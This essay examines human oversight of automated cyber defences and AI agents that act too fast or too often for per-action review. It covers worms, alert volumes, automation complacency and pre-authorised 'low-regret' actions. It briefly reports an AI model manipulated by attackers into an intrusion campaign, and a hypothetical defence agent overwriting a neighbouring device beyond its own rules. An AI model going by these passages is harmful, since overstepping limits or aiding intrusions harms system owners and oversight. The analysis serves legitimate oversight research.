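# Overseeing AI agents that act too fast for human review

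## What does it mean to oversee an action that is over before anyone can look?

Human oversight of an automated system means that people can judge what the system does and correct or stop it. Its most familiar form is per-action approval, in which a person must approve each action before the system carries it out. Some systems act too quickly or too often for that. Software that defends computer networks does both, and a case from an electronics manufacturer illustrates its speed.

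Heinemeyer (2020) described the case in *How RESPOND Neutralizes Zero-Day Ransomware Attacks*, written for the security company Darktrace, whose product was running on part of the manufacturer's network. One computer had begun to read and write large numbers of files on a server it did not usually contact, and some of those files were turning into encrypted copies, which is typical of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files so that an attacker can demand payment. Darktrace's software detected the ransomware and, one second later, blocked the computer's unusual connections for five minutes, which stopped the encryption after four files. It then cut the computer off from every other device on the network for 24 hours. Nobody approved either step. This is a vendor's account of its own product, and vendors choose which cases to publish, but the timing is unsurprising for software of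 this kind.

The same difficulty now arises with general AI agents, which are AI models that pursue goals across many kinds of task by choosing their own actions and carrying them out with software tools. A plain chatbot produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, draw the line where the surrounding software lets a model's output change something outside the conversation, for example by running a database query, editing a program, operating a website or moving a laboratory instrument. An approval step would also sit in that software, which can hold an action until somebody answers or pass it straight through.

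### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on automation usually describe a person's role in relation to a loop, the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. One widely used set of definitions comes from Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which argued for a ban on fully autonomous weapons and classified robotic weapons by how much a human does. With a human in the loop, the weapon fires only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it can fire by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it selects targets and fires without human input. For automated systems in general, a person in the loop approves each action, a person on the loop watches and can stop the system, and a person out of the loop learns of actions only afterwards.

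The middle position, a human on the loop, can be hard to distinguish from full autonomy. Human Rights Watch cited the C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. It quoted the writer Peter W. Singer, who said the operator has about half a second to veto the system's decision and that few operators are willing to set their judgement against the machine's. Such an operator is nominally on the loop, but Human Rights Watch counted a weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision was so limited that the human might as well have been absent.

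DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, goes further and wants the US Department of Defense to drop the terms altogether. One complaint is that whether a person is in the loop or on it depends on how one defines the loop. For example, adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. If the loop is the driving of the car, the driver is in it, since the driver steers and decides when to switch the system on. If the loop is the control of speed and distance, the same driver is only on it. DiNapoli also objects that the terms set no minimum quality for the human's involvement and draw attention away from decisions people made before the machine acted.

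The ambiguity mostly goes away if we consider a single action and ask when a person could first have judged it. By that test, the manufacturer's staff were out of the loop for the one-second block and, at most, on the loop during the 24-hour quarantine. The point about upstream decisions still holds, because the human decision that mattered came earlier, when someone at the manufacturer put Darktrace's software in the mode that lets it act alone.

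### Too fast: the decision window

Per-action approval can fail because an action takes effect before anyone could judge it, or because there are far too many actions to review, even if each one leaves ample time for judgement. Discussions of "machine speed" tend to conflate these two problems.

Whether an action is too fast for human review depends on how its decision window compares with the time a competent person needs to review it. The decision window is the time between the moment an action becomes possible and the moment it is too late to matter. It usually closes gradually. In the ransomware case, more files would have been lost with each second of delay, so a late block would have been less useful than an early one but still worth something.

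The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reported that criminal intruders in 2025 took 29 minutes on average to move from the first machine they compromised to others on the network. The fastest took 27 seconds. The user study in *SherAgent* (2026) found that analysts need 10 to 20 minutes to investigate one high-severity alert. An analyst who starts at once would therefore finish 9 to 19 minutes before the average intruder reaches another machine, but would need at least 22 times as long as the fastest intruder takes. A person might reasonably approve a five-minute block on much less evidence than a full investigation provides, but would still have to notice the alert and make the decision within 27 seconds.

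A case Microsoft published shows how long each step took when software handled the whole response to an attack. Someone at QNET, a direct-selling company, opened a malicious file, and Microsoft's Defender software raised its first alerts at 09:23:20. Defender combined the evidence for 102 seconds before deciding to isolate the computer, began the isolation 14 seconds later, and completed it 12 seconds after that, at 09:25:28. If it had instead handed its finding to an analyst who needed ten minutes, the computer would have stayed connected until about 09:35. Microsoft suggests that such a delay could have let the attacker steal credentials and gain a lasting foothold, which is a reasonable guess about an attack that was stopped early.

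*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) turns the comparison into a rule, as part of a five-level scheme for deciding how much autonomy a security system may have. The rule divides the decision window by the time a competent review takes. If the result is below one, people cannot approve each action as it arises, so they must either authorise the action in advance, within limits, or not let the machine take it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) reached much the same conclusion about industrial plants. Where a failure develops within seconds and without warning, a reliable automatic response is necessary, whatever it costs to build. If nobody can build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the process should not be built.

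Keeping the approval step and telling the person to hurry leads to the half-second veto. Forbidding the action also has drawbacks, and how serious they are varies a great deal. A defender who forbids automatic blocking accepts that fast ransomware will sometimes succeed. Someone who forbids an AI agent to send emails unasked usually loses only some convenience, because the email can wait. Sometimes a small action authorised in advance can give people more time to decide on a larger one. The five-minute block at the manufacturer did this by halting the damage while evidence for the longer quarantine accumulated.

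Having time to review an action doesn't guarantee that anyone will review it. Heinemeyer (2019), in *Containing Cyber Threats with Autonomous Response*, described another ransomware attack, against a customer that had set the same Darktrace product to ask for human confirmation before acting. The attack took five days. An infected computer downloaded a suspicious program, made more than 160,000 failed connections while probing the network, and went quiet for four days. It then sent files to 38 other devices and compromised 28 of them. The software recommended a block at stage after stage, but no one approved it, and in the end at least 40 devices were encrypting files. Heinemeyer uses the case to argue for letting the software act alone. It may support that conclusion, but speed can't be the reason, because the security team had days to approve a block.

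### Too many: the reviewer arithmetic

As an illustration, suppose that a group of AI agents takes 2,000 actions an hour and that a person can judge each one in 30 seconds, which is optimistic. Reviewing every action would take nearly 17 hours of work for each hour the agents run, so it would require about 17 reviewers working without breaks. If each action needed the ten minutes that an analyst spends on a quick security investigation, it would require about 333 reviewers. Reviewing only 2 percent of the actions, or 40 an hour, would take one person 20 minutes of each hour at 30 seconds each.

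A person could judge any single action in this example, and an organisation with enough money could hire the 17 people. Few will, since the reviewers could cost more than the agents save. Zhu and Cai note more generally that confirming every action can wipe out the value of delegating the work. In practice, the same one or two people face the whole stream. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, observe that agents produce intermediate steps faster than their users can meaningfully review them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) documents that some users respond to hundreds of prompts in a session by switching the prompts off.

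The 2 percent sample takes little reviewer time, but it leaves 1,960 actions an hour unread. Ghanem argues that, at high volume, auditing a sample of actions within well-drawn limits catches more than approving every action does, and lists this as a hypothesis for experiments to test. On arithmetic alone, the claim looks doubtful. A random sample of 2 percent will contain, on average, 2 percent of the harmful actions, so tired reviewers who look at everything will still catch more if they spot more than one harmful action in fifty. The claim could still hold if the limits already rule out the worst actions, if the auditors pick the risky ones to read, or if errors repeat, so that finding one exposes the rest. These conditions are all plausible, but they depend on the particular design, and somebody has to check that they hold.

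### Why a hurried reviewer stops checking

Research on how well people monitor automation predates AI agents and is fairly discouraging. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on people working with automated systems and decision aids. They found automation complacency, the habit of checking a usually reliable machine too little, when people had several tasks at once and their manual work competed with the machine for attention. It affected both experts and novices, and simple practice did not remove it. They also found a related effect, automation bias, in which people miss problems that the machine fails to flag or follow its advice when the advice is wrong. Training and instructions did not prevent this bias, and it affected teams as well as individuals, so requiring a second person's approval may not solve the problem.

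It is easy to understand why reviewers start approving actions without reading them. Suppose one action in a thousand is harmful. A reviewer who judges 120 actions an hour will see about one harmful action in an eight-hour day and should approve all the rest. A reviewer who approves everything without reading it will be right 99.9 percent of the time, finish sooner, and see no sign that day of having made a mistake.

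Bainbridge wrote about operators of automated industrial plants, who watch a control system and take over when it fails. Drawing on earlier studies of vigilance, Bainbridge held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. A classic remedy was to make operators write down readings at intervals, but it did not work well because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Approval buttons on AI agents seem open to the same failure. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners reported that they click through familiar prompts and sometimes skip review under time pressure.

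Bainbridge's best-known argument is that manual and mental skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years only monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. Yet operators have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which demands more skill than ordinary running does. A monitor called on suddenly also lacks a current picture of the plant, whereas operators of manual plants would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Bainbridge found it ironic that the most successful automation, which hardly ever needs a human, may need the largest investment in training its operators.

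A competent review takes longer as the reviewer loses practice and has to work out from scratch what the system was doing. An organisation might measure its reviewers in the first month and find that they finish comfortably within the decision window, but two years later they may be too slow.

As a remedy, Ghanem would plant known faults among the items under review, count how many the reviewer catches, and schedule regular practice without the machine. On this view, a reviewer who never overrules a machine with a known error rate isn't reviewing, even if the official procedure counts it as review. Bainbridge thought it a mistake to raise a control system's failure rate artificially, because operators would stop trusting it. The two disagree less than they seem to, because a fault planted in a review queue need not affect the running system, and reviewers who know that some items are tests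 have no reason to conclude that the system has got worse. However, planted faults take up reviewing time, which the volume of items has already used up.

Applying these findings to AI agents still involves some inference. The experiments that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed predate language models, and the paper by Mitchell and colleagues is a position paper that combines this older research with early studies and users' own reports. However, there is little evidence against the inference. Zhu and Cai examined the tests of Magentic-UI, a research prototype built around human approval of an agent's actions, and concluded that the tests do not show that such supervision stays effective over long periods or at high volume.

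Cyber defence engineers gave up on approving every action and moved human judgement to other moments, using three substitutes for review. The first is setting limits in advance. An accountable person authorises an action envelope, which is the set of actions the machine may take without further approval, with bounds on each. The second is isolation, in which engineers run the system in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what it can reach or damage. The third is audit and rollback, in which people check all or some of the recorded actions afterwards and, if an action was wrong, restore the system to its earlier state.

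## Why were cyber defences built to act without asking a person?

The case for letting security software act alone goes back largely to computer worms. A worm is a program that copies itself between computers by exploiting a software flaw, so it can spread without anyone opening a file or clicking a link. A worm disrupted the internet in 1988, but few large outbreaks followed until 2001. Researchers then measured how little time defenders had to respond to two worms, Code Red in July 2001 and Slammer in January 2003.

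### Code Red and Slammer

The Code Red worm attacked web servers running Microsoft's IIS software. Each infected server probed random internet addresses and infected any vulnerable server it reached. *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) reports that the worm infected almost 360,000 machines in fourteen hours, and that recovering from it and its later strains cost an estimated $2.6 billion or more.

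Defenders had some time to respond, because the number of infected machines doubled only about every 37 minutes. Some administrators blocked incoming web traffic by hand or filtered out messages containing the worm's code, which protected parts of the internet. But administrators took sixteen days to fix the flaw on most of the affected machines, and thousands still had it after six weeks. Moore and colleagues concluded that human administrators could not routinely intervene in under 24 hours. This delay has more to do with how organisations work than with how quickly a person can judge a threat.

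The Slammer worm, also called Sapphire, would have spread too fast for even an administrator who was watching to stop it. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software and began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on a Saturday. Moore, Paxson and colleagues estimated in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that infections at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second. The worm reached more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and infected at least 75,000 in total.

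Slammer was fast mainly because it was small. Code Red had to open a connection to each machine it probed and wait for an answer. Slammer fitted into a single 404-byte packet that needed no answer, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its internet connection allowed. Infected machines sent about 4,000 copies a second on average early in the outbreak, and the fastest one the researchers observed sent 26,000.

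The Slammer worm contained no code for destroying or stealing anything, but its traffic alone did a lot of damage. *Slammer Worm Dissection* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) lists cancelled flights, failures in part of Bank of America's cash machine network, and failed data-entry terminals for the emergency call service in Bellevue, Washington.

Many sites began blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour. This eased the congestion but did not limit the infection, because the worm had already reached almost every machine it could infect. The same researchers noted that a stealthier worm could have stopped transmitting after ten minutes. Defenders might then have needed hours or days to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the infected machines. The researchers saw no conceivable way for administrators to respond to threats this fast, and called for defences that detect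 and respond automatically.

### How quickly a defence has to react

*Internet Quarantine* models worms with an equation from epidemiology:

di/dt = βi(1 − i)

Here i is the share of vulnerable machines infected by the worm, and β is the contact rate, the number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine reaches per unit of time. The rate of new infections is proportional to i because every infected machine sends probes, and to 1 − i because a probe has no effect on a machine that is already infected. For a worm that picks addresses at random, β equals rN/2³², where r is the number of probes each infected machine sends per second, N is the number of vulnerable machines, and 2³² (about 4.3 billion) is the number of possible addresses.

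While i is small, the equation gives exponential growth with a doubling time of ln 2/β. A doubling time of 8.5 seconds corresponds to a β of about 0.08 per second. Calculating β from Slammer's probe rate gives a similar value of 0.07 per second (4,000 × 75,000 / 4.3 billion), or one doubling every ten seconds.

Going from one infected machine to 75,000 takes about 16.2 doublings, or 138 seconds at 8.5 seconds per doubling. Growth is a little slower under the full equation, because later probes increasingly hit machines that already have the worm. By that equation, Slammer would have infected half of the vulnerable machines after 138 seconds and 90 percent after 165.

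The real worm took several minutes longer because it ran out of bandwidth. If 75,000 machines had each kept sending 4,000 probes a second, the total would have been 300 million a second. The measured total levelled off at around 55 million after about three minutes, because copies of the worm were competing for the same connections and some networks shut down under the load. The congestion Slammer caused, rather than any action by defenders, slowed its spread.

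Moore, Shannon and colleagues used simulations to estimate how quickly a defence must react to contain a worm like Code Red, or a more aggressive one. In their ideal case, every machine on the internet takes part in the defence, and all the machines learn of an infection at the same moment. The reaction time includes detecting the worm, sharing the alert and starting to block the worm.

The researchers compared address blocking, in which every machine ignores traffic from machines known to carry the worm, with content filtering, in which every machine drops any message containing the worm's recognisable code. The simulations also allowed for bad luck, since a worm that happens to find a few victims early spreads much faster. After four hours, a worm like Code Red had infected 55 percent of vulnerable machines on average, and no more than 80 percent in 95 percent of simulations. The researchers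 used the 95 percent standard throughout, rather than the average.

| Probes per second from each infected machine | Longest reaction time, blocking addresses | Longest reaction time, filtering content | Share infected after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (simulated Code Red) | 20 minutes | 2 hours | 1% |
| 100 | 3 minutes | 18 minutes | 10% |
| 1,000 | about 18 seconds | 2 minutes | 10% |

The 18-second figure is an extrapolation from the row above it, and assumes that a worm sending ten times as many probes leaves a tenth of the time to respond.

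Address blocking is more demanding than content filtering because defenders have to identify each newly infected machine separately, and each one can send probes freely until they do. The outbreak dies out only if they block a typical machine before it infects another. An infected machine takes 1/β on average to find a victim. For the simulated Code Red this is about 20 minutes, which matches the limit found in the simulations. A content filter needs only one update to stop every copy of the worm, so the worm can spread freely only until that update.

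At ten probes a second, the simulated Code Red would double about every 14 minutes, whereas the real one doubled about every 37, so defenders in 2001 had more time than the table suggests. Slammer spread much faster, and by the same reasoning, address blocking would have had to react within about 12 seconds of each infection. To hold an average Slammer outbreak to 1 percent of vulnerable machines by filtering, defenders would have had to install the filter across the whole internet within about 80 seconds of the worm's release.

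### Why speed was not enough

All of these figures assume that everyone takes part, which is unrealistic. Moore, Shannon and colleagues therefore reran the simulations with only some networks filtering, using a map of the internet's networks on the day Code Red struck.

In one version, the 100 best-connected internet providers filtered everything that crossed their networks, which covered 99.7 percent of the paths between networks with vulnerable machines. Against a worm sending 100 probes a second, this defence could not keep the infection below 18 percent over 24 hours, even if it reacted in under a second. Before the block begins, a worm that fast has already infected enough machines to keep spreading through the remaining 0.3 percent of paths.

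Containment depended heavily on which networks filtered traffic. When half of the customer networks filtered at their own borders, the defence could hold infections to 1 percent of vulnerable machines only if the worm sent no more than about two probes a second. When the 100 providers filtered instead, the limit was 30. In the Code Red simulation with a two-hour reaction time, filtering at three quarters of customer networks left more than 25 percent of vulnerable machines infected, whereas filtering at the 40 largest providers kept infections under 5 percent.

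The map is now 25 years old, so the exact percentages probably don't carry over, though the general result seems more durable. Removing a person from the approval step shortens the reaction time, but once that time is short enough, the gaps in a defence matter more than its speed. Faster software also would not get 40 competing companies to install the same filter.

Automatic defences could also block traffic that people needed. Slammer did not raise this problem because it used a network port (a numbered channel for a particular kind of traffic) that hardly any critical service needed, so blocking the port disrupted very little. *Slammer Worm Dissection* notes that a similar worm could have used the port for ordinary web traffic or for looking up website names. Blocking that port might have done more harm than the worm, and an automatic defence could do that harm within seconds, before anyone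 noticed the mistake.

### Floods, alerts and fast intruders

Distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, like worms, are a reason to automate defences. In a DDoS attack, an attacker uses many machines to flood a website or network with traffic until it stops working. Cloudflare (2026), whose network carries and protects a large share of web traffic, stopped 18.2 million floods aimed at the network layer in the third quarter of 2026, or one every 0.44 seconds. Of these, 96 percent ended in under ten minutes. In its report on the first half of 2026, Cloudflare described record-breaking floods that lasted only 35 seconds and concluded that there is no practical window for a person to intervene.

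This is clearly true of a 35-second flood, but less obvious for one that lasts nine minutes, which an engineer on duty might well notice and block. The stronger argument for blocking such floods automatically is their number. At more than 8,200 an hour, even 30 seconds of attention for each would take about 69 people working without a break. Cloudflare sells automatic protection, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but blocking that many floods by hand seems impractical. A mistaken block also does fairly little harm, because the network discards some traffic for a few minutes and can then let such traffic through again.

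Alerts pose a similar problem of volume. Security Management's *Artificial Intelligence Is the Weapon and the Target, CrowdStrike Report Finds* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike's threat hunters identify more than 14 million leads a day for further analysis. Over a year, these result in roughly 36,000 notifications to customers about a likely malicious incident, or about one for every 140,000 leads. Several leads can belong to the same incident, so the true ratio is probably less extreme, but software clearly has to do most of the sorting.

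Going by the same numbers, an error rate that is acceptable in software that sorts alerts would be too high for software that disconnects people's computers. Suppose a program blocked something whenever it judged a lead to be malicious, and was wrong about only one harmless lead in a thousand. Across CrowdStrike's customers, it would make about 14,000 mistaken blocks a day, compared with about 100 real incidents.

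General AI agents are adding to the number of leads to investigate. CrowdStrike's *Threat Hunting Report* (2026) found that activity by AI agents now produces 2.5 times as many leads as manual activity does. Much of this activity is legitimate work by customers' own software, which makes real attacks harder to pick out.

Human intruders are usually slower than worms because they have to look around and make choices. CrowdStrike reported that criminals took 29 minutes on average to move beyond their first machine, but some attacks were very fast. In one intrusion in 2025, attackers began copying data out within four minutes of getting in. In another, described in the *Threat Hunting Report*, a group went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes.

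Criminal groups often specialise, with one group breaking in and another carrying out the ransomware attack. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which draws on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident response business, reports that the median time between the break-in and the hand-off to the second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. In a post for public-sector readers, Google Cloud (2026) says this makes human-speed triage, the sorting of alerts by urgency, obsolete.

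That conclusion is too strong. The time fell so far mainly because the first group now often installs the second group's malware, or sets up a hidden connection for that group, during the original break-in. This makes the hand-off nearly instant, but the second group may still take hours to do anything serious. An analyst can no longer safely leave a minor-looking alert until the afternoon, but it does not follow that human triage is useless. Mandiant's investigations also showed some intruders getting slower. The median time that intruders went undetected rose from 11 days to 14, which Google Cloud attributes largely to long-term espionage and to North Korean operatives working in IT jobs, where defenders are held back more by a lack of evidence than by a lack of speed.

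### Defenders cut off from their operators

Sometimes nobody can approve an action because the machine is out of reach. *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems* (Kott, Pihelgas and Panico, 2018) gives this as a reason for autonomy, alongside speed. Kott, Pihelgas and Panico were part of a NATO research group that produced a paper design for software called the Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent.

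*Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2018), the group's fuller report, considers a single military vehicle, ship or drone whose computers an enemy has infected. Ordinarily, the vehicle would send data to a central site, where experts would find the malware and remove it remotely. But in battle, the enemy may be jamming communications, or the vehicle may have to keep radio silence to avoid detection. The crew, if there is one, is unlikely to have the skill or time to remove the malware, so software on the vehicle would have to do it.

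Kott and colleagues acknowledge that the software may have to delete or quarantine programs, and that this may "break" a friendly computer, disable something important or destroy data. They argue that commanders must weigh this risk against the death and destruction that the enemy could cause if the software did nothing. Rules of engagement would govern destructive actions. A remote controller could observe, direct and modify the software whenever communications allowed, and the software would act on its own when the link failed.

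An appendix works through an imaginary 28-second example, with timings that the group chose only for illustration. The defensive software on one device detects suspicious activity at 0.2 seconds and almost immediately requests instructions from its command centre. It gets no answer, so at 3 seconds it sends a request to the software on two neighbouring devices. At 10 seconds it stops waiting for advice, which has taken up nearly all of the time so far. At 12 seconds it cuts off the suspected malware's communications and diverts it into a decoy system.

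The example becomes more worrying at 23 seconds, when a late reply arrives from one of the neighbours with an invalid digital signature. The software concludes that the enemy has compromised this neighbour, quarantines or destroys the code there, and overwrites it with a copy of itself. This seems to break the report's own rule, stated elsewhere, that the software may take destructive actions only on the computer where it resides. An invalid signature is also fairly weak evidence of compromise on a jammed network, where interference might have damaged the message.

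Isolation is a strong argument for letting a drone under electronic attack act autonomously, but it doesn't support autonomy in an ordinary office network, where an analyst can usually reach the affected computer. Civilian organisations also can't cite the risk of death in battle to excuse a program that breaks their own systems.

### Has human approval become the weak point?

AI has made the older arguments about speed more pressing. In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a state-linked group had used an AI model to do most of the work in a campaign of intrusions. Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute in 2026, describes how the attackers persuaded the model that it was carrying out an authorised defensive exercise. The model then scouted about thirty organisations, found and exploited flaws, and collected credentials. The attackers stepped in at only a handful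 of decision points rather than approving each action.

In June 2026, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier AI could transform both attack and defence within months rather than years. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders, says UK official* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that software makers had since issued patches at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Three months is too short to judge with confidence, and much of the patching may have been a response to the AI-driven discovery of flaws that worried the agencies.

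Jan Kallberg of the US Army Cyber Institute argued in C4ISRNET in 2020 that defenders no longer had time to wait for approval. He said they should authorise responses in advance, as Cold War planners did when ballistic missiles cut their decision time from days to minutes. He admitted that defenders would plan for scenarios based on their own, possibly mistaken, picture of their systems, and that attackers could probe an automatic defence repeatedly until they learned how to avoid triggering it.

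A 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief criticises human approval more directly, arguing that a cycle that includes a human decision runs at human speed, however quickly AI gathers and interprets information. If the reviewer can't independently check the AI's work in the time available, the review also becomes rubber-stamping, and approval delays the action without making it any safer. The piece still favours having people make most defence decisions. It proposes either slowing or narrowing a system until people can check its work independently, or admitting that the system is autonomous and designing controls for it accordingly.

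Oktenli agrees that review often comes too late, but proposes that the system should, by default, pause before a high-stakes action and abort if no authorisation arrives within a limited time. This makes sense for a weapon, where wrongly doing nothing is usually safer than wrongly acting. It is less useful for defending a network from ransomware, because failing to block the attack also does damage.

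The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) makes the best-developed argument on the other side in *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026). In it, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. He starts from the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that "all offensive problems are technical problems, and all defensive problems are political problems".

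One reason is that success is often harder to detect in defence than in attack. An attacker's tool gets a clear signal when an exploit works or malware contacts its owner, and automated systems are good at problems like this because they can keep trying until the signal appears. But if a company changes a firewall rule and no attack follows, the rule may have worked, or there may have been no attack to stop.

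Mistakes also do more harm to defenders than to attackers. An attacker usually loses little when an attack fails, and can try again. A defender acts on live systems that people depend on, so a bad patch can cut off staff who work remotely, and a bad firewall rule can stop part of the business. Martin reports the argument that a person therefore has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it. Chismon adds that if a botched defence brought down the company's IT, some board members would think it hardly better than a successful attack, except that they could confront the defender.

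Heaton (2026), in *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*, explains the organisational side of the NCSC's case. Better security often has to wait for a budget to replace an old server, a convenient time to install patches, or permission to change a firewall when nobody is sure what the change might break. An AI product can't settle any of these. Security is also only one of the victim's many business costs, whereas the attacker's whole job is breaking in.

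The two sides disagree less about blocking than about changing systems. The NCSC would judge the risk of automating an action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Discarding flood traffic for five minutes is low-risk by most of these criteria, and there may be only seconds to decide. Patching a company's main database is high-risk by several of them, because it is hard to predict what the patch will break and a failure could stop the whole business.

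The argument from speed is also weakest for patching, although *The Cipher Brief* uses patching as its main example. It cites an industry tracker showing that the average time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first known exploitation fell from about a year in 2021 to under a day in 2026. CrowdStrike found that, when exploit code was public, 88 percent of the exploitation it observed in the first half of 2026 came within 48 hours of the code's release. These numbers are alarming for a company that patches once a month, but they still leave a competent engineer enough time to review an urgent patch. Removing that review won't help much if the patch then waits three weeks for a maintenance window.

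This could change, because the tracker's maintainers project an average of one hour by the end of 2026 and one minute by 2028, which would leave no time for a normal review. Record numbers of patches could also overwhelm reviewers, even if they have time to review any one of them. The outcome depends on whether organisations can shorten the rest of the process first. Slammer's victims had six months to install a patch, and if they had done so, they would not have needed a defence that reacts in 80 seconds.

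In July 2026 the NCSC announced plans for Cyber Shield, a national system that would use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* (2026) quotes the NCSC's reasoning that attackers could soon "move at machine speed and greater scale". Chismon's article, published two months later, treats making autonomous defensive actions safe enough as an unsolved research problem. It recommends starting with low-risk tasks such as summarising threat intelligence for human analysts. Heaton describes the NCSC's starting point as tools that advise a person, cover a limited set of systems and make mistakes that are easy to undo.

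## How do defenders decide in advance what a machine may do?

If automatic defences should begin with actions that are easy to undo, someone has to work out in advance which actions those are. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), a non-profit in Maryland, has published a detailed method for this, developed with funding from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

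The method deals with indicators of compromise, which are signs of attack that a defence can look for or block, such as an internet address that criminals use or a known malicious file. Organisations can subscribe to long lists of them. *Applying “Low-Regret” Methodology for Response to Indicators* (Frick, 2021) reports that evaluating them takes so much work that many security teams don't try to use them.

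APL sorts responses by how much a defender would regret a mistake. Blocking something is low-regret if it is extremely unlikely to disrupt the organisation's operations, whether or not the warning was correct, and high-regret if it might. The definition ignores how dangerous the threat is and how strong the evidence is, so nobody has to settle either question before the machine acts.

### One indicator from arrival to block

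Suppose that a state government receives a warning that a ransomware group is using a certain internet address. Under Frick's method, software takes the address through these steps:

1. It applies local rules about what looks potentially malicious, and drops the address if the warning seems to be a false positive.
2. It asks the organisation's security tools whether they already block the address. Frick thinks that no analyst should ever have to look this up.
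3. It compares the address with an allow list of addresses, websites and files that the organisation relies on. If the address is on the list, the software leaves it alone and sends the warning to an analyst.
4. It searches the organisation's records for any user or program that has ever contacted the address. If it finds none, it blocks the address at once.
5. If it does find a contact, it gathers more evidence from logs and from services that rate the reputation of addresses. It blocks the address if the evidence meets a threshold that people set beforehand, and otherwise opens a ticket for an analyst.

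Frick recommends making every block easy for an analyst to undo, in case someone later needs the address, and keeping a record of the blocks for regular review.

These steps define an action envelope for blocking addresses, and the check for local use settles most cases. In APL's earlier pilots, up to 99 percent of the indicators that weren't false positives had no history of local use, so software could block them immediately. Running this check early also saves money by avoiding some reputation lookups, which use bandwidth and licences.

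The check's reliability depends on the organisation's records. *IACD & FS ISAC Financial Pilot Results* (Frick, 2018) described an example workflow in which the software searched the last 30 days of logs. A tax website that the payroll department visits once a year would usually look unused in those logs, so an automatic rule would block it if somebody wrongly reported it as malicious.

The few indicators with a local history are the most worrying. If a computer in the organisation has contacted the address, either the organisation needs that address or the computer may be infected and already communicating with the attacker. The method quickly handles the many threats that haven't arrived yet, which leaves analysts more time for the few that may have.

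Organisations that distribute warnings can do some of the sorting before they send them. In *Applying “Low-Regret” Methodology for Cyber Threat Intelligence Triage* (2021), Frick suggests checking how recently a website's name was registered, since a new site is less likely to be critical to anyone's work. A distributor can also keep an allow list for a whole industry. Frick argues against waiting for proof that an indicator is malicious, because attackers have often stopped using it by the time the proof arrives.

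### When is it worth acting before checking?

Whether a machine should act at once or wait for a person is a question of expected costs. Let p be the probability that the alarm is true, L the loss that the defender avoids by acting now rather than after a review, and D the damage that a mistaken action does before somebody reverses it. Acting at once makes sense if

p·L > (1 − p)·D

The left side is the average gain from not waiting, and the right side is the average harm from being wrong. L has to be larger than D if half of alarms are true, and more than 99 times as large if only one in a hundred is.

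L is usually smaller than the total loss from an attack. If an analyst can review the alarm in ten minutes and the attacker needs an hour to do any harm, L is close to zero, however bad the attack would eventually be. D depends on how quickly someone notices a mistake and reverses it, so making an action easier to undo can justify automating it even if the alarms get no more accurate. The rule leaves out the cost of the analyst's time. Including it would favour acting at once. The rule also uses averages, which may not suit an organisation that a single bad outage could ruin.

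Johns Hopkins APL's *High-Benefit/Low-Regret Automated Actions as Common Practice* (2018) makes a similar comparison without numbers:

| | Low regret | High regret |
|---|---|---|
| **High benefit** | Removing malware, or locking an account after repeated failed logins. Vendors already automate this. | Installing security patches, or dealing with a compromised website that the business depends on. The amount of automation depends on the organisation's appetite for risk. |
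| **Low benefit** | Blocking a suspect address that nobody has ever contacted. This is the best place to add automation. | Disruptive responses to unconfirmed threats. People should investigate first. |

APL supports adding automation where the benefit is low because it reasons that security products already handle the low-regret actions with a high benefit. Blocking an unused address depends on local conditions that vendors don't know about, so they rarely do it by default. APL also noticed that many organisations insist on approving the actions of their own tools, but let an antivirus vendor take the same actions without knowing how it decides.

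### Why most alarms are false

Even a good detector can have a very low p, because attacks are rare compared with ordinary activity. Suppose that a network produces a million events, of which ten are malicious. A detector catches 99 percent of the malicious events and raises a false alarm on 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. It will then raise 9.9 true alarms on average and about 1,000 false ones, so

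p = 9.9 / (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 1%

The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy without considering how rare the thing it detects is. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) worked through the consequences for a small site with a few dozen computers. He assumed that the site logged a million records a day and had two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records.

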